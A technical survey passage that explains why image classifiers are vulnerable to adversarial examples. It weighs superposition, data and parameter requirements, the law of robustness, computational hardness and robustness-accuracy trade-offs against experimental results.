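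Interference between features stays small on natural inputs because most features are absent from any one input. If a network stores 1,001 features in 286 dimensions and spreads their directions as evenly as possible, two directions typically overlap by about ±0.05. An input that fully activates five features then adds at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the readout of an absent one. A ReLU with a bias of −0.3 removes this interference, but it also reduces the readout of a feature of strength 1 to about 0.7.

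If an attacker changes the strength of each of the 1,000 other features by 0.01, choosing each sign to match the sign of the overlap, the readout rises by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5. This is usually enough to pass the threshold, although the feature being read is still absent. As with the linear score, random signs have a much smaller effect, typically moving the readout by only 0.016.

When the directions of n features are spread evenly in m dimensions, a perturbation of a given L2 length can move a readout √(n/m) times as far as it could if the features didn't overlap. Doubling a layer's sensitivity therefore takes four times as many features per dimension.

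### The first link to adversarial examples

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) first showed this effect in trained networks. Its toy model compresses a list of feature values into a smaller hidden layer, then reconstructs it with ReLUs. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the model stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

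Elhage and colleagues then attacked larger toy models with perturbations 10% as long as an average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data would not help such a model, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations 80% as long as the input. They were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

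### Changing superposition, and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with a toy model of 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, which they measured as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. To attack a model, they added a little noise to the input, because a ReLU that is switched off has no gradient, and then took one gradient step.

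Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. In a pair, each feature interferes only with the other and lowers the other's readout, so the ReLU can remove most of the interference. With the kind of attack Elhage's group had used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so this experiment did not vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a model look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are switched on. They also tested whether making models more robust reduces superposition, without making features rarer. Adversarial training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs made the toy models more robust and reduced their features per dimension. In one pair of models they compared closely, the average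 overlap was twice as large without adversarial training as with it. But the robust models were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so something else probably helped.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the second experiment and looked at which features the adversarially trained models dropped. In one test, 30 of the 100 features had large values (up to 6) and 70 had small ones (up to 0.2). The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 small ones at every level of sparsity. This result was nearly inevitable, because no model could reconstruct the small features under attack. When each feature is present 20% of the time, the attack's budget is about 1.3, more than six times the largest value a small feature can have.

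Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a model abandon fragile features, which reduces superposition because the model has fewer features to store. If real networks work this way, they may become robust because they stop using fragile patterns in the data, and the drop in superposition may be only a by-product.

### Evidence from ResNet18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet18s that other researchers had trained either ordinarily or adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Autoencoders limited to 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

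Gorton and Lewis take the robust network's smaller reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition and say that they have no other hypothesis for it. Another fairly simple hypothesis is that the robust network's activations vary mainly in a few directions, in which case eight directions would reconstruct them well however much its features overlap. Standardising the activations, as they did, does not rule this out, because it equalises the scale of each unit but leaves the correlations between units. Training the same autoencoders on random activations with the same correlations would show how much of the reduction in error comes from this.

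Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on ordinary and attacked images. After the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD but only to 128 under the one-step attack. Earlier in the network, PGD raised the count by 12% to 39%. In September 2025, they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated these differences.

PGD activated many features, as an attack that works through interference should. But the autoencoders were trained on ordinary images, so they might need more dictionary directions to represent any unfamiliar pattern of activations. A useful control would be to alter images in some other way that moves the activations equally far.

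Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not run the most important experiment, which is to test whether changing it also changes robustness.

### Robustness with more features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on small fully connected and convolutional networks and on ResNet-18. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly the total activation is shared among the dictionary's features. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total, the effective number of features is

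F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

Adversarial training raised F on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity gains features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity has to use fewer features.

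These results contradict the simple prediction, but they don't show that robust networks have more interference, because a layer with unused dimensions can add features at right angles to the old ones. The measure also depends on the autoencoder's settings, as its inventors acknowledge. Neither this measure nor Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction error directly compares the features' directions.

### Predicting the perturbation

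Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by studying the directions a network uses to score its classes, which they could read from the weights of the last layer. They began with an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. After any perturbation, they could find the correct answer by adding up the evidence again, which is impossible with photographs.

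Their network has no nonlinear units. It compresses the input x into a few dimensions, h = Wx, and gives class c the score u_c · h, where u_c is that class's direction. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the scores of a wrong class k and the right class j by (u_k − u_j) · Wδ. For a given L2 length, the gap changes most when

δ is proportional to Wᵀ(u_k − u_j).

So the attacker should change each input number in proportion to the overlap between that number's direction in the compressed layer and u_k − u_j. In trained networks, each input number's direction was close to that of the class it supports.

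Suppose three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71) in a two-dimensional space. The best perturbation for changing the answer from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The largest change is to class 3, even though it is neither the right answer nor the target. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71) instead, the evidence for class 3 would not change.

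PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity with the formula of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. This agreement is weaker evidence for the role of superposition than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the score gap, which PGD is designed to follow. The match would therefore be close with or without superposition. An attack that uses no gradients still reached a similarity of 0.55 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

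Varying the number of dimensions is a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With eight classes in two dimensions, robust accuracy was 11.1%, compared with 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions. The number of classes is similar, so the difference comes mainly from tighter packing.

However, whether full width eliminates adversarial examples entirely depends on the task. A linear network with enough dimensions can compute the exact rule that determines the labels, so it has no errors for an attacker to find. A network that labels photographs might still make such errors, even if all its features are perpendicular.

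The account is most informative about when adversarial examples transfer between networks. Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change their overlaps, so it doesn't change the best perturbation either. Two networks should therefore share adversarial examples if their overlaps match. Stevinson's group trained networks with seven classes in two dimensions from different random starts. When the inputs were independent, the networks learned different arrangements of directions, and 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes around a ring tended to appear together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

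Researchers can measure these overlaps before running any attack, which they usually can't do with shared data features, so they can use this account to predict when attacks will fail to transfer as well as when they will succeed. But the evidence comes from networks with one simple design, and we don't yet know whether overlaps predict which image classifiers will share adversarial examples.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

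Stevinson's group then trained vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a grid of small patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. They attacked the networks and recorded how each perturbation pushed the scores of all the classes. They compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps, leaving out the original class and the target, whose scores any successful attack must push in the expected directions. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 2/255:

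| Width of the bottleneck | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation with the predicted pattern | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 0.61 | 0.89 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 0.43 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 13.8% |

Much of the 0.89 correlation follows from the bottleneck having only two dimensions. Two numbers determine all ten scores, so the scores can't change independently. If the class directions were evenly spaced around a circle, and a successful attack moved the activations in any direction within 90 degrees of the predicted one, the average correlation would be about 0.64. The observed value is well above this baseline.

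The last column comes closest to the missing intervention in a real image classifier, and the result does not favour superposition as the main cause. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 cut the average overlap to a fifth, but robust accuracy rose by barely two percentage points. Of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterwards fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues read the steady robust accuracy as evidence that vulnerability does not simply reflect reduced capacity. The steady accuracy also suggests that attacks work about as well when the class directions overlap little.

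The experiment changed only the last layer, so interference in earlier layers could still explain the failures. Accuracy also varied widely. ResNet-50s with the same bottlenecks would allow a fairer comparison, because their accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%.

Networks without an inserted bottleneck can also confine their activations to a few dimensions. In vision transformers with 384 dimensions, strengthening the penalty on large weights twentyfold reduced the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation from 29 to 6. The correlation with the predicted pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But the researchers used the lowest penalty in their other experiments, and at that penalty the pattern was barely visible. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and say that it may matter most where capacity is scarce.

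### Are neurons less mixed than researchers thought?

Much of the original case for superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread this evidence. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

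Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, the image classifier with the best-known examples of mixed neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, at least 99% were interpretable. Comparing how easily adversarial attacks fool the original and improved versions would show whether mixed neurons make a classifier vulnerable.

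Two papers from November 2026 support the general finding in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron responded to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but added the name "John" in both cases.

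*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have one dominant role, though some mix unrelated roles. Owen Lewis co-wrote both this paper and the one that attributes adversarial examples to superposition.

However, a neuron can respond to several features even when the features' directions do not overlap. For example, two features might lie along the perpendicular axes of a plane, with one neuron per axis. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but the features' directions are still perpendicular and do not interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by overlapping directions rather than mixed neurons.

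Neurons can have overlapping outputs even if each one represents exactly one concept. In a transformer, the neurons in each layer add their outputs to a shared list of activations called the residual stream. The vision transformers described above have 1,536 neurons per layer but only 384 dimensions in the residual stream, so the neurons' output directions cannot all be perpendicular. With four neurons per dimension, the rule for evenly spread directions gives a twofold increase in sensitivity for each layer's output.

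The new findings therefore remove one reason to believe in superposition, though feature directions may still overlap. They also weaken Gorton and Lewis's explanation of why adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret, which is that they have less superposition, so each neuron responds to fewer features. If most neurons already respond to only one feature after ordinary training, adversarial training has less mixing to remove.

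The measurements also use ordinary inputs, where weak activations matter little. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each piece of text, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. An anonymous forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same limit on the loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

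An attack based on interference would work through many weak activations at once. If image classifiers fail this way, setting weak activations to zero should make them more robust while barely affecting their accuracy. Testing this would require attacks adapted to the modified network, because zeroing activations can also hide the gradient that attacks use.

### Vulnerability without superposition

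Models can be vulnerable without storing many features in few dimensions. A linear classifier computes a single score, so it doesn't compress features this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues made theirs misclassify nearly every digit. Random two-layer networks are also vulnerable, though they have learned no features.

Stevinson and colleagues respond to the linear explanation by arguing that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while the geometry of superposition determines which directions are sensitive. That may be true of their bottleneck networks, but in a linear classifier the weights alone determine the sensitive directions.

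Networks with ReLUs can also be fragile even when their features don't overlap. In Min and Vidal's cluster tasks, the network with one unit per cluster and no biases falls far short of the best possible robustness, even though its units' directions are all perpendicular. Adding dimensions would not help, because there are already enough for each unit to have its own perpendicular direction.

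## How much data, model size and computation does robustness need?

Besides having a layer with too few dimensions, a network can have too few training examples, too few parameters or too little training time. If one of these shortages causes adversarial examples, they should become rare once the missing resource is plentiful.

### Accuracy from one example

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a task in which robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

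x = yθ + σz

where θ is an unknown vector of length √d and z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. Suppose that d is 3,072, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 4.8, so the noise in each coordinate is almost five times the signal. A simple learner multiplies each of its n examples by its label and averages the results. This gives weights w that equal θ plus noise of size σ/√n per coordinate. The learner then classifies new inputs by the sign of w · x.

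On a new input, the score in favour of the right label averages about d, because the errors in w are unrelated to θ and mostly cancel. Its standard deviation is about σ√(d(1 + σ²/n)). With one training example, the average is therefore 2.36 standard deviations above zero, and the classifier is right 99.1% of the time. For large σ, the ratio of the average to the standard deviation with one example is close to √d/σ², so one example is enough in any dimension if σ grows no faster than the fourth root of d.

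As with any linear score, an L-infinity attack with budget ε can lower this one by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. In this sum the errors in w do not cancel. After one example, the average size of a weight is 3.9, although the entries of θ all have size 1. At a budget of 0.5, the attack lowers the score by about 1.96d, nearly twice what the classifier had to begin with:

| Training examples | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
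|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 1.2% |
| 4 | above 99.9% | 43% |
| 9 | above 99.9% | 93% |
| 16 | above 99.9% | 99.6% |

Using θ as the weights gives almost perfect accuracy under the same attack, so a robust classifier exists throughout. To get close to it, the learner has to make εσ/√n smaller than about 1, which takes on the order of ε²σ² examples, or ε²√d when σ² is on the order of √d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner can do much better, because robust accuracy is close to guessing with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples. Bhagoji and colleagues later extended the gap to other norms with a tight bound, as Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) note in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*.

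The gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt's group also studied inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any L-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, so a network that rounds its inputs needs no extra examples to be robust. Handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, are closer to this case than photographs are.

### What extra images did in practice

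On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. We would expect this gap if the network had too little training data.

The extra data does not need labels. In the Gaussian task, a learner can label new inputs with an accurate but fragile classifier, then average them all. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tried the same approach on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional images and raised robust accuracy by more than five points over earlier methods. RobustBench lists their network's 59.53% robust accuracy as the best result for 2019.

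Artificial images helped even more. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) reached 66.10% in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, and Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.69% with a better image generator in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The generators were trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the artificial images added no new observations of real objects. They presumably made it easier for adversarial training to use the information already in the training images. If so, real examples, which the Gaussian theory counts, were only part of what the networks lacked.

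The Gaussian theory also has trouble explaining the results of ordinary training. In the Gaussian task, averaging enough examples produces a robust classifier without adversarial training. But CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and still has adversarial examples. That may be too few images, but the large robustness gains on CIFAR-10 all came from combining more data with adversarial training.

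### The law of robustness

Fitting n numbers usually takes about n adjustable parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about d times as many. Their theorem applies when the labels are partly random and a model with p parameters fits them more closely than the noise should allow, so that it has memorised some of the noise. The model's Lipschitz constant is then at least on the order of

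√(nd/p)

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise and the fit. To keep the Lipschitz constant near 1, p has to be about nd.

The main idea of the proof is easiest to follow with labels decided by coin tosses:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. If the inputs have typical length 1 and their distribution is concentrated, the function's values at almost all inputs lie within about L/√d of its average.
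2. That average cannot be close to both 1 and −1. To fit the labels, the function must take unusual values at about half of the inputs. Leaving out constants, the chance of this at one input is about exp(−d/L²), and the chance of fitting all n labels is about exp(−nd/L²).
3. Up to logarithms, a model with p parameters of limited size can compute about eᵖ noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
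4. This chance is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which is the same as L being at least about √(nd/p).

A model can achieve the rate by storing every training input and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and placing a smooth bump of the right sign around each input.

Bubeck and Sellke measured fit by squared error, but later work also covers classifiers. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues extended the result to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) shows that a classifier also needs on the order of nd parameters to combine low training error with high confidence relative to its Lipschitz constant.

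### The bound for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so nd is about 154 million. Suppose the images have length 1 and the network's score is 1 or −1 at each of them. A network with Lipschitz constant L then cannot change its answer within a distance of 1/L. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the law gives these values:

| Parameters | Smallest possible L | Distance 1/L, as a share of the image's length |
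|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 1.8% |
| 1.5 million | 10 | 10% |
| 36.5 million | 2.1 | 49% |
| 154 million | 1 | 100% |

The standard CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench tables has 36.5 million parameters, yet perturbations with just 1.8% of the L2 norm of a mid-grey image can fool it on every test image. According to the table, a network of that size could be more than twenty times as robust, so the law does not explain why this network is so fragile.

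The theorem's constants weaken the guarantee further. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version in which the square root is multiplied by at most 1/512. With 50,000 parameters, this reduces the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant from 55 to about 0.1, before the logarithm lowers it further. Any function that fits opposite labels on inputs of length 1 already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The theorem therefore shows how the required model size grows, but its proven constants are too small to give a useful bound for a dataset like CIFAR-10.

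Bubeck and Sellke's own comparison with experiments, which they call "highly speculative", replaces the number of pixels with an effective dimension, the number of directions in which images really vary. For handwritten digits they assumed a value between 15 and 150. With 60,000 training images, nd is then between about 1 million and 10 million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The 3 million figure is closer to nd than to the number of training images.

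In "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry", Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models for ImageNet need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robust networks had at most about a billion. Their estimate assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. They also mention a published estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, though they doubt that it suits their theorem. With that value and the 1.28 million training images of the usual benchmark, the number of images times the effective dimension is only 51 million, and a ConvNeXt-L already has about 200 million parameters. The prediction for ImageNet thus depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure for this purpose.

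The law also assumes concentrated data, although it allows a mixture of several concentrated groups. Without that assumption, Wu and colleagues proved only a bound on the Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p), which no longer requires extra parameters in proportion to d. Peter studied an intermediate case, in which unusual values are somewhat more common than the original theorem allows. The full law still holds in that case if the number of parameters, times a logarithm, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. Above that threshold the guarantee weakens, and a Lipschitz constant near 1 may require only about n√d parameters. For CIFAR-10 that would be 2.8 million instead of 154 million. Photographs seem to be much less concentrated than points on a sphere, so it is unclear which version applies to them.

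### The conjecture about two-layer networks

The universal law grew out of a narrower conjecture. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) proposed that a two-layer network with k hidden neurons that fits n generic examples has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k), however large its weights are. A smooth fit would then take roughly one neuron per example, while a fit that need not be smooth takes about n/d neurons, where d is the input dimension. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, n/d is about 16.

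*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved the conjecture for bounded weights, and Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers weights that grow at most polynomially. Unlimited weights are harder to handle because step 3 of the proof needs a finite list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke gave a counterexample showing that the law is false for three-layer networks with unlimited weights.

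*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proved the two-layer conjecture for ReLUs and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU unit puts a crease in the function, where the slope jumps. Creases along different hyperplanes cannot cancel everywhere, and the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot jump by more than 2L. A smooth network can therefore be rewritten with bounded weights, whatever its original weights were, which makes the list of functions finite again.

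Shmalo used generative AI to draft and revise the paper. OpenAI's large collection of AI-written proofs from October 2026 does not seem to go further, since *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection from it, lists no law of robustness among its topics. The conjecture remains open for smooth activations, except in very narrow networks, and nobody has removed the logarithm in the general case.

### A large network need not be smooth

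The universal law of robustness sets a minimum size for smooth networks that memorise noise, but it does not imply that larger networks are smooth. Bombari and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds of simplified network. The first trains only the last layer, on top of random features, and stays fragile however many parameters it has. The second becomes robust once the number of parameters passes about nd, the number of training examples times the input dimension.

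Shmalo trained two-layer networks on 192 random points with random labels and penalised large weights to keep the functions smooth. Going from 24 neurons to 384 lowered the smallest Lipschitz constant the conjecture allows from 2.83 to 0.71, but the measured constant fell only from 5.52 to 4.75. Smoother fits may exist, because the penalty was indirect and training did not reach the true minimum, but adding neurons was not enough for the optimiser to find them.

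A small network isn't necessarily fragile around typical images. The Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all its training data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The steep parts may lie only around memorised examples. The law of robustness also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't memorise noise, for instance because training stopped early. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped.

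Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a network with 267 million parameters on 50 million generated images. For that network, going from 50,000 examples to 50 million raises √(nd/p) from about 0.8 to 24, yet robust accuracy improved. This is consistent with the theorem, because the network need not fit the noise in 50 million labels. But it makes nd/p a poor guide to how robust a real network will be.

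### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

Even with enough data and parameters, training may not produce a robust classifier if finding one takes too much computation. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that for a broad range of tasks, whenever a robust classifier exists, an algorithm with unlimited time can find it from relatively few examples. They also constructed a task where no algorithm in a large class can find a robust classifier in limited time.

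The inputs follow the same normal distribution in every direction except a secret one, along which the two classes occupy separate, alternating layers. Anyone who knows this direction can classify robustly by checking which layer a point is in. But the layers match a normal distribution so closely in their mean, variance and higher moments that an algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many such averages to find the direction. Most gradient methods work from such averages. The input also has one extra coordinate that reveals the label through a small difference in value. A linear classifier easily learns to use this coordinate and is accurate, but an attacker can easily reverse the difference.

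*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) builds similar tasks from cryptography. In outline, each input contains its label twice, once as a single unencrypted bit and once in a long encrypted message that can be read only with a secret key. An error-correcting code protects the message, so it can be recovered even after an attacker changes many of its bits. A fast and very robust classifier exists that uses the key. But learning to classify even slightly better than chance under attack, without being given the key, would mean breaking the encryption, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse).

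Both constructions resemble the account based on non-robust data features, since training picks an easy, fragile pattern over a robust one. In these tasks, an efficient learner that stops using the fragile pattern has no other pattern it can learn, so adversarial training would leave it guessing. On photographs, adversarial training does far better than guessing, with robust accuracy now above 70% on CIFAR-10. Computational hardness might still explain part of the remaining gap, but nobody has shown that photographs contain robust patterns that are infeasible to learn.

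Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that any task with this kind of hardness can be used to build cryptographic tools such as one-way functions. If telling cats from dogs robustly were hard in this sense, that task could be used to build them too.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits the error rate under attack into the ordinary error rate and the share of inputs that the classifier gets right unaltered but wrong after some change within the budget. The paper's training method, TRADES, minimises the ordinary loss plus a constant β times the largest change in the network's predictions that altering the input within the budget can cause. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under a 20-step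 PGD attack from 49.14% to 56.61% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example where the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. The inputs lie on a line, and the true label alternates between intervals no wider than the distance an attacker can move an input. The perfect classifier is then always right without an attack and always wrong under one, while a classifier that gives every input the same answer is right half the time in both cases. But the attacker in this example moves inputs to places where the true label is different, so the perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the definition used for photographs.

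Photographs of different classes seem to be well separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the smallest L-infinity distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes was about 0.21, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. A classifier that compares an image's distances to the nearest example of each class would therefore be perfectly accurate and robust on all of these images. But that classifier misclassifies most new photographs, so the measurement doesn't show how to learn both accuracy and robustness.

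The loss of accuracy from robust training may instead come from limited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proved that adding correctly labelled examples can make a linear model less accurate, even when one set of weights is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

Adding a correctly labelled example can increase a learner's error, as a case with two inputs shows. Suppose the right output always equals the first input, so the true weights are (1, 0), and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit its data. The first input has a variance of 0.1 and the second a variance of 4. With no data, the learner picks (0, 0), and its average squared error is 0.1. Now add the example (1, 1), correctly labelled 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (½, ½), and the error rises to 0.1/4 + 4/4 = 1.025. Adding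 a second example, (1, −1), also labelled 1, fixes the weights at (1, 0) and reduces the error to zero.

Adversarial training adds examples in a similar way, and they may lead the network to errors in directions that its data do not constrain. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for noiseless linear regression, unlabelled data can entirely remove the loss of ordinary accuracy if the robust model must also match an ordinary model's predictions on that data. On CIFAR-10, the same method improved both ordinary and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training alone. More data would not remove the trade-off in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that it can recover at least some of the lost accuracy on photographs.

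### What scaling laws predict

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fitted curves that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. Earlier record-holding networks had used more computation than their robustness required. Bartoldson's group balanced these resources better and beat the previous record with 20% less training computation. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, which still leads the RobustBench ranking.

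The same curves rise slowly and level off at about 90% robust accuracy, however much data or computation is used. Vulnerability could still come only from a shortage of data and computation, because the test itself seems to set this limit. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and they estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer show their original class. Those images are not adversarial examples, and a perfect classifier would also fail the test on them. The budget of 8/255 is apparently too large for some of these tiny pictures, even though the unaltered ones are well separated.

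If that is right, the gap to be explained on CIFAR-10 is about 16 points, and more resources should eventually close it, though Bartoldson and colleagues consider the amount needed impractical. Theories that attribute vulnerability to a shortage of data or parameters predict that robust accuracy rises with resources, but not how fast it rises on photographs. The Gaussian task gives only a required number of examples, and the law of robustness gives only a required number of parameters.

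More data and larger models have also helped on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. They report an L-infinity robust accuracy 11.4 points above the previous record, though the RobustBench tables do not include this result. Data and model size grew together, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

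In a newer fit across many kinds of model, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks falls by 13.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. That rate is an average over random perturbations, masks placed over the image, and collections of corrupted or stylised pictures, none of which involves searching for the worst case. On this average, attacks on a ResNet-50 succeed almost half the time, compared with 100% for worst-case attacks.

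## What do general theories of deep learning predict about vulnerability?

Researchers devised most of the accounts so far to explain adversarial examples. A general theory of how networks learn would be more convincing if it predicted the same failures, because nobody would have adjusted it to fit them.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics. It would describe how training moves a network's weights, and it would predict coarse statistics of the result, not the value of every weight. They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

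- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Networks without nonlinear units, for example, learn the strongest links between input and output first.
- Networks often behave more simply as they get wider or deeper, so theorists can calculate what happens in the infinite limit.
- Some measured quantities follow simple laws, such as the scaling laws for the loss.
- Theorists can separate the effects of training settings, such as the learning rate, from those of network size.
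- Networks with different architectures and training data often develop similar internal representations.

The paper does not mention adversarial examples. Its ten open directions are solvable models of deep nonlinear learning, a theory of natural data, the kind of complexity that training minimises, a definition of internal features, the link between finite and infinite networks, the elimination of hand-tuned settings, the exponents of scaling laws, the curvature of the loss, the principles of good optimisers, and the similarity of differently trained networks. Progress on several of these would help explain vulnerability. For instance, the kind of complexity that training minimises matters because minimising the size of the weights can produce fragile networks, as the cluster tasks showed, while minimising sensitivity to the input would not.

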